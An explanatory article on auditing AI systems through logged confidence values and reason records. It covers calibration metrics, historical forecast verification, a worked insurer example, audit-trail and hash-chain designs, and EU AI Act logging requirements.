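# Using logs of AI confidence and reasoning to audit performance in particular kinds of decision

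## What a confidence record is and what an audit can ask of it

An AI system can store each decision with an estimate of how likely it is to be right and a note of what the estimate was based on. Auditors can later use these records to check the system's performance. The method works best for narrow questions, such as how well the system made one kind of decision about one group of people under one way of working.

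Such questions tend to come months after staff have acted on thousands of a system's outputs, when a regulator or the company's own board wants to know how well it did on, say, travel insurance claims. The accuracy figure from before launch isn't enough to tell them, because it came from other cases and probably from a mixture of several kinds. Rerunning the old cases may not be enough either, if the supplier has since changed the model. The auditor has to work from whatever the system stored at the time, which may be little more than a list of dated answers if nobody planned for the question.

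### Values, conditions, records and contexts

A *confidence value* is the number or grade, such as 0.95 or "high", that a system attaches to an output to express how likely the output is to be right. The term covers quite different quantities. In *CACTUS as a Reliable Tool for Early Classification of Age-related Macular Degeneration* (2025), a study of software that sorts patients by the state of an eye disease, confidence is the average distance between the score of the chosen class and the scores of the others, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An 80 on that scale means that the chosen class scored well above the others, so an auditor can't assume that the software is right about 80 in 100 such patients.

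So the confidence value is not enough by itself. A *confidence condition* is a recorded fact on which the value depends: how the system produced it, what evidence the system had, what it assumed, or whether the input lay within the intended range. Suppose a system judges that a water damage claim is covered, with a confidence of 0.80. That value may depend on photographs in the file, on the policy wording in force that month, and on an assumption that the pipe burst suddenly rather than leaking since spring. If the assumption turns out to be false, the 0.80 is of little use in assessing this claim.

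The closest published concept to a "confidence condition", which is not an established term, is the "knowledge limits" principle of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of four properties that an explainable AI system should have. Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. It can overstep these limits if the input is outside its domain, such as a picture of an apple given to a program that classifies birds. It can also do so if the input is the right kind but its confidence in the best answer is below an internal threshold, such as when a photograph is too blurred to show the species. In either case, the paper recommends that the system declare the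 limit and withhold a judgement.

Their principle governs what a system does when it produces an output, whereas a confidence condition is a recorded fact, which matters most when the system answered anyway. Suppose the bird program named a species for the apple with a confidence of 0.9. If the record shows that the input was outside the intended range, an auditor can later find all such cases and check how they turned out.

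There is no general threshold for "sufficient" confidence. According to *CACTUS as a Reliable Tool for Early Classification of Age-related Macular Degeneration*, it depends on how much risk is acceptable in the application and on the cost of gathering more information or consulting another specialist. A confidence of 0.80 might be enough to pay a small claim without further checks but far too low to refuse a large one.

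A *confidence record* is the stored entry that links one output to its confidence value and confidence conditions. The part of the entry that gives the grounds for the output is the *reason record*. A *decision context* is one kind of decision, made about one population under one workflow, with its own consequences of error. One model can serve many decision contexts. For example, household claims and travel claims at the same insurer are separate contexts even if the same model processes both, because the policyholders, the documents and the consequences of a mistake differ.

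### Reconstructing one decision, scoring many

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. Objective evidence is data that support the existence or truth of something, and audit criteria are the requirements the auditor compares that evidence with. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, such as a firm's arrangements for quality control, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the specific competence needed.

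A confidence value is unusual in being both audit evidence and a criterion. If a system assigns 0.95 confidence to each of a thousand outputs, about 950 should be right, and an auditor can check this without an outside standard. The organisation itself still has to write down how accurate the system must be for the decision at hand, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging in AI systems, defines *auditability* as the capability to collect the evidence an audit needs about a system's operation and use, and to make that evidence available. It adapts the definition from a cloud computing standard, replacing "cloud service" with "AI system". Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that the standard, which is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, had reached its final-draft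 stage, so the wording may still change.

An auditor can use a store of confidence records to ask two different questions: whether someone can reconstruct a particular decision, and how often the system was right in a particular decision context.

Much current writing on auditability concerns reconstruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes auditability to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an AI agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Ordinary logs often don't make this possible. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that chooses among candidate actions for AI agents under a set of policies and stores a record of each choice. Its designers compared that record with the log of a more common kind of checker, which admits or rejects one proposal at a time. They posed six questions that an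 auditor might later need to answer from the stored information alone. The checker's log was enough to answer two: whether the request was admitted and, if not, why it was rejected. It did not show which capability served the request, what other options were considered, or whether a compliant alternative existed, and it held too little information to derive the decision again. The control layer's record was enough to answer all six, and the designers re-derived all 10 decisions they tested from it.

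Ten decisions is a small test, and the people who built the system chose the questions. The explanation for the gap is still sound, because an entry that holds one proposal and one verdict cannot contain the alternatives. But none of the six questions is about whether the decision was right, so an auditor could answer all six for a badly mistaken decision.

To find out how often a system is right, the auditor needs many *outcome labels*, which are later findings that particular outputs were right or wrong. One wrong output with a confidence of 0.95 is no evidence that the confidence value is faulty, because even if the value is accurate, about five in every 100 such outputs will be wrong.

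### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Scoring many outputs means measuring more than one property. One is *accuracy*, the share of outputs that are right, which doesn't depend on confidence values. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. One might give low confidence to most of its mistakes, so that a person can catch them, while the other's mistakes look just like its correct answers.

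*Calibration* is agreement between confidence values and the share of outputs that turn out to be right. In a well-calibrated system, about 70% of outputs with a confidence of 0.70 are right, and the same holds for every other value the system uses. If fewer are right, the system is overconfident; if more are, it is underconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a population of outputs, not of a single answer. In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

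That model lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence values separate right outputs from wrong ones. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right output has a higher confidence value than a randomly picked wrong one. Random confidence values give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the values rank the outputs, so halving them all could ruin a system's calibration without changing its AUROC.

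Current models can match on one of these properties and differ on another. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested several AI models on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images and had them give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, giving at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs but being right in only 84.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 0.9 in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. That is weak evidence of underconfidence because the runs are so few, but Opus 5.5 also gave less than 0.7 in 37.4% of its runs and was still right in 79.0% of those. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both have an AUROC of 0.79, so they rank their answers equally well, but they use different parts of the scale. Opus 5.5 had an average confidence of 0.72 when it was right and 0.57 when it was wrong, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.89 and 0.80. A confidence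 of 0.80 is therefore about average for a wrong answer from GPT-6.1 Sol and above average for a right answer from Opus 5.5.

Confidence and accuracy also varied with the kind of question. Opus 5.5's average confidence fell from 0.71 on questions the models could answer by computing from recorded variables to 0.63 on questions that need a map, while its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 78.8%. Confidence therefore fell about half as much as accuracy. A single calibration figure for the whole test would hide this, which is a good part of the reason to audit one decision context at a time.

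An organisation that uses a model will seldom find even an overall calibration figure in the developer's documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the reports gave calibration, though each gave scores on dozens of tests. A developer's figure would in any case describe the developer's test questions, so the organisation has to keep its own record to measure calibration on its own decisions.

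### Weather forecasts and intelligence reports

People scored confidence in this way long before AI systems existed. Meteorologists used to credit W. E. Cooke, writing in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, though Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, traced parts of the idea further back. By 1950, forecasters had argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts, partly because anyone who knew the grading scheme could hedge to get a better grade instead of reporting what they expected. The best-known step came from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters state probabilities and receive a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the probability and the outcome. Under that rule, forecasters do best by stating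 the probabilities they actually believe.

Brier also sorted 85 rain forecasts into bands by their stated probability and worked out how often it had rained in each band, as an auditor of confidence records would do today. When the forecast probability was 0.80 or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts carried information, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but Brier wrote that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful. It also matters how often the forecaster uses each band, because the most useful forecasts lie near 0 and 1.

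The closest human counterpart to an AI confidence log comes from Canadian intelligence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for a government assessment unit between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numeric probability, chosen from nine points between 0 and 10 out of 10. These numbers appeared only in the internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the division later determined whether each event had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts were worded too loosely for a clear verdict. After these and some smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

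About 94% of the analysts' forecasts fell on the correct side of 0.5, and the AUROC was 0.94. Mandel and Barnes rate the calibration as very good. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points, a quarter smaller than in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. The errors were mostly towards underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes fitted a correction that moved forecasts of 0.75 up to 0.9 and forecasts of 0.1 down to 0. The analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy makers, which looks like professional caution.

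Reviewing individual reports would probably not have revealed this pattern, because a forecast of 0.75 looks like a success when the event happens, and nobody investigates it. The pattern appears only across hundreds of forecasts, and only if someone recorded the probabilities at the time and someone else later checked the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes say that intelligence organisations seldom do either. They also warn other organisations against using the Canadian result as a reason to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own forecasts.

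The same researchers later examined forecasts in which analysts had used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* covers 3,622 forecasts, of which they could convert and code 2,013. The analysts were again very well calibrated and again underconfident. This is mildly encouraging for systems that give confidence as grades, provided someone defines the number each grade stands for.

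### An insurer's log

A hypothetical example illustrates these terms with a log small enough to check by hand. An insurer uses an AI system to judge whether a policy covers a claim. The system has issued 10,000 judgements, 8,000 on household claims and 2,000 on travel claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60. Household claims and travel claims are separate decision contexts. The insurer eventually learned whether every judgement was right, information that few real logs include. Correct judgements of "covered" and "not covered" both count as right.

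| Decision context | Confidence value | Judgements | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household claims | 0.95 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Household claims | 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,640 |
| Household claims | 0.60 | 1,000 | 620 |
| Travel claims | 0.95 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Travel claims | 0.80 | 600 | 390 |
| Travel claims | 0.60 | 400 | 220 |

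## Deciding what to record and protecting it from change

The insurer's table uses three facts about each judgement: its decision context, its confidence value and whether it was right. These facts show that the system's most confident judgements were right less often for travel claims than for household claims, but not why. The supplier may have updated the model halfway through the year, the search tool may have kept finding an old edition of the travel policy, or many travellers may have sent documents in languages the system handles badly. An auditor can only tell these explanations apart if the insurer stored more facts about each judgement when the system made it.

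### The fields of a record

An entry starts with the output as staff received it, since nobody can mark a judgement right or wrong without knowing exactly what it was. It also lists the alternatives that were open to the system. If the workflow allowed only "covered" and "not covered", some wrong refusals may have happened because the system could not choose "ask for more documents", and an auditor who saw only the chosen answer would blame the model for them.

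Each confidence value needs a note of how the system produced it. A model can state a number when asked for one, or software can calculate a number from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated answers to the same question. If an insurer changes its method in May, the values from before and after the change have to be scored separately, and without the note nobody could tell them apart.

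Recording version numbers for the model, the prompt and any tools lets the auditor check whether performance changed when one of them did. The prompt is easy to forget because staff can edit it quickly without telling anyone, but adding a sentence about being cautious could shift every confidence value the model gives.

The entry needs a reference to the exact documents the system had. The claim file at the time of the audit can't replace this reference, because policyholders who receive a refusal often send more documents, and the later file may contain a medical report that would have changed the answer. The entry also needs flags for unusual input. The ISO/IEC draft on logging includes outlier inputs and inputs from outside the system's domain among its triggers for writing an entry. A flag needs at least three settings: inside the range, outside it, and not checked. A blank that could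 mean either "inside the range" or "not checked" is of little use to the auditor.

The retrieved evidence field records whatever the system looked up, such as clauses of the policy, and the edition of each document. An auditor can use this field to find every judgement for which the system had retrieved a withdrawn edition. The auditor needs to run tests to find out whether the system relied on what it retrieved, because the field doesn't show this.

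The entry should also record the threshold rule in force. An insurer might let the system act alone at a confidence of 0.90 or above, then lower the threshold to 0.80 in a busy month, and that change affects which claims a person reviewed. The workflow should record the decision context when the decision is made. An analyst who sorts claims into contexts after seeing the results could unintentionally put the failures in a separate context and report the rest as a success.

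If a person took part, the auditor needs to know what that person saw and did. ISO/IEC gives a user override as an example of a logged event. Logging overrides alone isn't enough, because a missing override could mean that the claims handler agreed or never opened the claim. The auditor also needs to know what the handler saw, because someone who has just read "not covered, 0.95" on a screen is not an independent check on whether the policy covered the claim.

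Finally, the entry needs an identifier that links it to the outcome, such as a successful appeal or a court ruling, which may be recorded months later in another department's software. A claim number may not be specific enough, because the system might judge the same claim three times as new documents come in, and the auditor has to know which judgement the ruling overturned.

Here is an invented entry for one of the insurer's travel claims.

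| Field | Stored content |
|---|---|
| Request number | 7,412, from the claims system |
| Record format | 3 |
| Time of output | 14 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Decision context | Travel claims |
| Output | Not covered |
| Alternatives | Covered (the form had no other option) |
| Confidence value | 0.80 |
| Method | The model stated a probability after its answer; software rounded it to 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60 |
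| Versions | Model build of 11 February 2026; prompt 14; policy search tool 3.2 |
| Input | Claim form, booking invoice and doctor's letter, with a fingerprint of each |
| Range flags | Claim type: inside. Amount: inside. Language: outside (letter in Portuguese) |
| Retrieved evidence | Travel policy, January 2026 edition, clauses 4.2 (cancellation through illness) and 4.5 (existing illness) |
| Assumption | The illness began before the customer bought the policy on 3 February |
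| Threshold rule | Act automatically at 0.90 or above; otherwise send to a handler |
| What the handler saw | Output, confidence value and clause 4.5; a link to the letter, which the handler did not open |
| What the handler did | Accepted the refusal after 50 seconds |
| Outcome key | Claim T-20931, request 7,412 |
| Integrity | Fingerprints of the previous entry and of this one |

In practice, the handler's two lines would arrive some minutes after the rest, as a second entry under the same key. The table shows both entries together.

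The entry helps an auditor investigate the refusal, though it doesn't show whether the refusal was right. The assumption about when the illness began probably came from the doctor's letter. The handler didn't open that letter, which was in a language outside the intended range. One such claim could be bad luck, but if the auditor reviews every travel claim with a language flag and finds a large share of the errors there, the insurer has a problem to fix.

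An organisation will need to revise its list of fields after logging begins. According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the relevance of logged events changes after that. The entry therefore includes a format number. If the insurer adds a field in June, an auditor can tell from the number that the March entries lack the field because it did not exist yet.

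### Two published designs

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) designed a log for the whole life of a language model, from choice of training data to handling of incidents. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record, protected against unnoticed change, from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. Their log records technical events and human decisions in the same sequence, so a reviewer can see both who approved a model version and when it went live.

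The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the tools that engineers already use and write an event whenever something relevant happens, such as the start of a training run or a change to the prompt template in live use. People also write events, such as when a manager approves a release or temporarily waives a safeguard and enters the reason and scope of the decision. The second layer is an append-only store, which accepts new events but no edits to old ones. The third is an interface through which auditors check that nobody has altered the log, filter it by model or deployment, and export what they need. The design can also log these exports to record who inspected which evidence.

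Ojewale and colleagues use two invented incidents to show why an audit trail is needed. In one, a bank's assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's advice and then learned from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model version the customer was talking to, which prompt template was active, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. With an audit trail, investigators could filter for the assistant's events around the date of the complaint and read them in order.

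The other incident concerns NoteAssist, which drafts visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. A patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them from visits where the doctor had used the assistant. The reviewers again need the version and template history, but they also need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. This human part of the confidence record described above is the part organisations are most likely to lack, because a doctor clicking "accept" doesn't look like an event that needs logging.

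In both cases the trail establishes the basic facts but doesn't answer the main question. The bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice, and the clinic still has to review patients' charts. Ojewale and colleagues state that a trail shows the order in which events happened, but not that one caused another.

The design has a larger gap for measuring performance. Its core fields cover the time, the actor, the type of event and the model, dataset and deployment concerned, but none is for a confidence value. An organisation could put one in the free-form "details" field. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show the design working. For each live request, it records a fingerprint of the request and the response, the response time and an optional short preview. An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm that a response kept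 elsewhere is the original, but can't recover the response from it. The insurer would therefore need a fuller log as well as the trail before anyone could score a single judgement. Ojewale and colleagues also leave open whether auditors do better work with such a trail, and suggest that future studies examine this.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) starts instead with the reasoning behind a single commitment. The name stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, a fixed format for recording what a system claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim required, the evidence offered for it, which tests it passed or failed, what was missing, and the verdict. "Typed" means that each claim is labeled by kind, because a causal claim needs different evidence from a plain prediction.

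The format requires a TRACE record containing a verdict before the system makes any lasting change, such as storing a memory or clearing a plan for action. Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with a flood rescue. A predictive model confidently predicts that a rescue plan will succeed, but its own scores indicate that the prediction has little support and that the situation is unfamiliar. The system therefore records a hold on the plan and a request for a limited observation, which a drone supplies. The system then adds a revised claim without erasing the old one, and clears a different branch of the plan.

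The flood example is the clearest published case of a high confidence value undermined by its own confidence conditions, but Chang and Chang present it only as an illustration. They specify a full evaluation and leave it to later work.

The TRACE paper states that TRACE doesn't improve a system's reasoning. It describes an eight-stage procedure for writing the records but doesn't claim that the procedure is the best one. It also doesn't offer a general measure of reasoning quality. The scores in a TRACE record measure compliance with a declared policy about what a record must contain. A refusal of request 7,412 could score well, with every field complete and every step in order, and still be wrong because someone misread a date in the doctor's letter.

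### How a hash chain exposes changes

A record is weak evidence if someone could have improved it afterwards without leaving a trace. Ojewale and colleagues guard against this with a *hash chain*. A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string that works as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Their library uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

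Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The first entry has none before it, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. The example below shows a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim A: covered, 0.80 | GENESIS | 4f1a |
| 2 | Claim B: not covered, 0.95 | 4f1a | c07e |
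| 3 | Claim C: covered, 0.60 | c07e | 91d2 |

To write entry 2, the software joins the content "Claim B: not covered, 0.95" to the previous fingerprint, 4f1a, and calculates the fingerprint of the result, which is c07e. It joins c07e to the content of entry 3 in the same way, so entry 3's fingerprint, 91d2, depends on everything that came before it.

Suppose claim B turns out to have been covered, and an embarrassed employee changes the 0.95 in entry 2 to 0.60. An auditor later recalculates each fingerprint in order. Entry 1 still gives 4f1a, but entry 2 now gives, say, 38b5 instead of the stored c07e, so the check fails there. If the employee also replaced the stored c07e with 38b5, the check would fail at entry 3, which still records c07e as the previous fingerprint. Deleting entry 2 would fail the same check, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose fingerprint is 4f1a.

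An employee who can rewrite the whole file can hide a change to entry 2 more easily, by recalculating the fingerprints of that entry and every later one. This takes a computer a moment, even for the insurer's 10,000 entries, and produces a consistent chain. The employee could also cut entries off the end. If they delete entry 3 and everything after it, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file shows that there were ever more. Replaying the chain is therefore not enough on its own to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can use it for this.

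The remedy is to store a fingerprint somewhere the insurer can't change it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping service. If the insurer deposits 91d2 there on Friday evening, anyone who rewrites the chain on Monday will get a different fingerprint for entry 3, and the auditor can detect the change by comparing the two. The deposit doesn't disclose anything about the claims. It protects only the entries written before it, so the insurer should make deposits often enough that each prediction is likely to be covered before its outcome is known. Once a day is plenty for travel claims, but a system that predicts events less than an hour away would need much more frequent deposits.

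Timing matters more for a confidence value than for most facts in a log, because a confidence value is a forecast, and a forecast recorded after the event is useless as a test. This mistake can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the insurer forgot to store confidence values until June, and an analyst fills the gap by running the spring claims through the system again. If the supplier has updated the model since then, the new values describe a different model. If the claim files now contain the rulings on appeal, the model can use those rulings when it produces its confidence values, and it will look much better calibrated than it was in the spring.

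The software should write the confidence value as soon as the system produces it, and the outside deposit should follow before anyone learns the outcome. Adding the outcome label to the original entry would break the chain, so the label and any corrections go into new entries under the same key. If someone discovers in May that a range flag from March was wrong, the auditor should be able to see both the original flag and the correction.

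### Entries that are missing or false

A hash chain protects only the entries the software wrote. If the logging component crashes for an afternoon, or an engineer turns it off for a certain kind of claim, the chain continues without a visible break. The missing entries can distort an audit. Of the insurer's 1,000 travel judgements at 0.95 confidence, 200 were wrong. If 60 of those had never reached the log, every fingerprint would still match, but the auditor would count 800 right out of 940, or 85% instead of 80%.

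Sequence numbers help auditors find missing entries, but the claims system should assign them before it sends each claim to the AI system. If the logging component numbers entries as it writes them, an entry it never wrote leaves no gap. When the claims system assigns the numbers, a log that goes from 7,411 to 7,413 is missing a request, and the auditor can ask what happened. The totals should also agree, with 2,000 travel judgements in both the insurer's claims system and the log. An auditor can also compare the log with a source outside the insurer, such as the supplier's bills if the supplier charges per request.

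TRACE's rule is that no lasting change may happen without a record. If the software can't send a refusal until its log entry exists, a judgement is unlikely to be acted on without being recorded. However, a fault in the log then stops claims handling. Some organisations will accept that for refusals but not for something like emergency medical help abroad. They need to decide in advance what happens when logging fails, and the ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to cover this where applicable, for example when the log's memory is full.

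False entries are harder to find. The search tool might have labelled an old edition of the policy as the January 2026 one, or the screen might show that the handler opened a document when they only scrolled past it. The log will store these errors, and the hash chain will protect them from change. Digital signatures, which Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding when several parties write to one log, can show who wrote an entry but not whether it is true.

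Auditors can find such errors only by comparing entries with something outside the log. An auditor can take a random sample of, say, 50 entries and check whether the recorded outputs match the letters customers received. For retrieved evidence, the auditor can open the stored file and check the edition printed on it. If the supplier still offers the old model version, the auditor can rerun some requests with the stored input to see whether the recorded output is plausible, although many models give slightly different answers each time.

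Mismatched clocks can also make a log false, though less seriously. The ISO/IEC draft recommends that the order of log entries match the order of events where technically feasible. If the clock in the claims software runs two minutes behind the AI system's, a handler can appear to have accepted a refusal before the system produced it. If the claims clock runs two minutes ahead, an entry the system made after an outcome arrived can appear to predate it.

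### What EU law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for spotting risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring the system after sale, and for monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives a minimum list of contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The list covers when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but it does not include a confidence value.

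The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates in July 2026. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

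Article 12 may not apply to the insurer's system, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not decisions on travel claims. The insurer would then keep confidence records to learn how well the system works, or because its regulator asks for them.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The Omnibus left both articles unchanged.

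Most of the practical detail will come from standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. The rest were still under development.

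Two of the unfinished standards concern logging. The international one is further along. The German standards body DIN lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but still shows the European adoption as a project. The other, prEN 18229-1, ties the international standard to the requirements of Article 12. It is the draft first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), which sent it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026. The catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

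The current wording of the CEN draft may matter more than a draft's wording usually does. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, announced a shortcut for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If members respond positively at the comment stage, the bodies skip the formal vote and hold any comments for the next version. A gap that a reviewer points out now could therefore remain in the published standard.

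Neither logging standard seems likely to require confidence values. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what logs must capture under the ISO/IEC draft: details of errors, the steps taken to handle them, and context such as timestamps and component identifiers. The list doesn't include confidence values. The opening clauses of the CEN draft don't mention them either, though they do say a log can include changes in the accuracy of AI predictions, which can be logged only if someone is already measuring accuracy.

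A company could follow the standards and still be unable to measure calibration for another reason. Under the ISO/IEC draft, risk determines which events a system logs. Such a log may contain many errors, attacks and overrides but few routine correct outputs. Without those, nobody can work out how often outputs with a confidence of 0.95 were correct.

Traceability, as the CEN draft defines it, serves a different purpose from a performance audit. For Article 12, the draft defines *traceability* as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The insurer's system could pass both checks, because it ran the approved version and judged only the kinds of claim it was meant for. Yet it was wrong about one in five of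 the travel claims on which it was most confident, and neither check would have revealed this. The draft defines *performance* separately, as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a log that is good enough for verifying conformity may not contain what an auditor would need to measure performance.

### Personal data, retention and cost

A full confidence record can be intrusive. The entry for request 7,412 involves a doctor's letter about someone's illness and records that a particular handler spent 50 seconds on the claim. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, storing facts about a document rather than its text where possible, and logging who consults the log. They add that having logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. An insurer that wants accurate data about what handlers read would be wise to promise that managers won't use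 it to rate them.

Privacy also conflicts with the hash chain, because a customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, and erasing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the letter outside the log, under stricter access, and put only its fingerprint in the entry. The insurer can then delete the letter without breaking the chain, but auditors can no longer check the judgement against the letter. A fingerprint is not always anonymous, because someone who has the fingerprint of a date of birth can calculate the fingerprints of every date in the past century and see which one matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, keeping that number secret, and deleting it along with the data.

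An insurer needs the outcome key to connect a judgement to a later appeal. If it removes names and everything else that links an entry to a claim too early, it will never learn whether the judgement was right. It can instead replace the claim number with a code and store the table linking codes to claim numbers separately, with access only for the few people who match outcomes to entries. It can destroy the table once the outcomes are in.

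The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short for this. If the insurer deletes entries after six months, the one from 14 March is gone by mid-September. Suppose the customer complains in July, and an ombudsman rules in November that the policy covered the claim. The insurer then learns that the judgement was wrong, but it has already deleted the record of the confidence (0.80), the model that produced the judgement, and the language of the letter (Portuguese). Entries that get an outcome within six months would tend to be the simple ones, so a calibration figure based on them could be misleading.

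Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft requires logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. By contrast, VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft recommends long-term storage only for logs that regulatory or legal purposes require. An organisation that wants to keep entries longer to measure performance should write that purpose down and check that data protection law allows it. The confidence value, versions, flags and outcome key take up little space and contain little personal information, so the organisation could keep them for three years and delete the documents after one. The insurer should base the period on how long its past disputes took, and make it long enough to cover the slow ones.

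Storage costs will rarely determine what a business like the insurer records. If each entry takes up 5 kilobytes, all 10,000 fit into 50 megabytes, less than many phone apps. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow the system down. Some ways of producing a confidence value also require the model to answer the same question several times. The largest expense is probably staff time, both for linking the claims software to the log and for tracking down outcomes that nobody would otherwise have collected.

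Ojewale and colleagues expect the volume of records to become a problem for systems that handle millions of requests, and they call for tools that summarise and search the records automatically. An organisation running such a system could keep a short entry for every output, with the confidence value, the versions and the key, and a full entry for a random sample. The software has to draw that sample when the output is produced, before anyone knows how the case will turn out. If staff keep full entries only for cases that later caused trouble, the auditor can see that a quarter of the failures had a language flag, but not whether the flag was just as common among the successes.

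## Choosing the confidence value and knowing what it measures

The entry for request 7,412 gives a confidence of 0.80 and records that the model stated a probability after its answer, but it doesn't record what that probability refers to. It could be the probability that the label, "not covered", is right, or that the whole answer is right, including the ground that the customer was already ill when buying the policy. If the system were an agent that also wrote to the customer and closed the file, it could be the probability that the claim would close without a successful complaint.

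The label and the whole answer have different probabilities of being right. If the label is right in 80 of 100 such claims, and both the label and the ground are right in 72, the confidence should be 0.80 for the label and 0.72 for the whole answer. If an ombudsman upholds the refusal under clause 4.2 instead of clause 4.5, the label was right but the whole answer was wrong. An auditor can't score the 0.80 without knowing which of them it described. The record should state the event in words, such as "the policy does not cover this claim", and how someone would establish whether it is true.

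Forecasts that a course of action will succeed can be far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It stated its chance for each one before trying. After they removed problems that already had solutions or had no clear statement, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 0.617, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because choosing problems with high forecasts favors those whose chances the model overestimated. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model settled four of the 17 with a forecast of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70.

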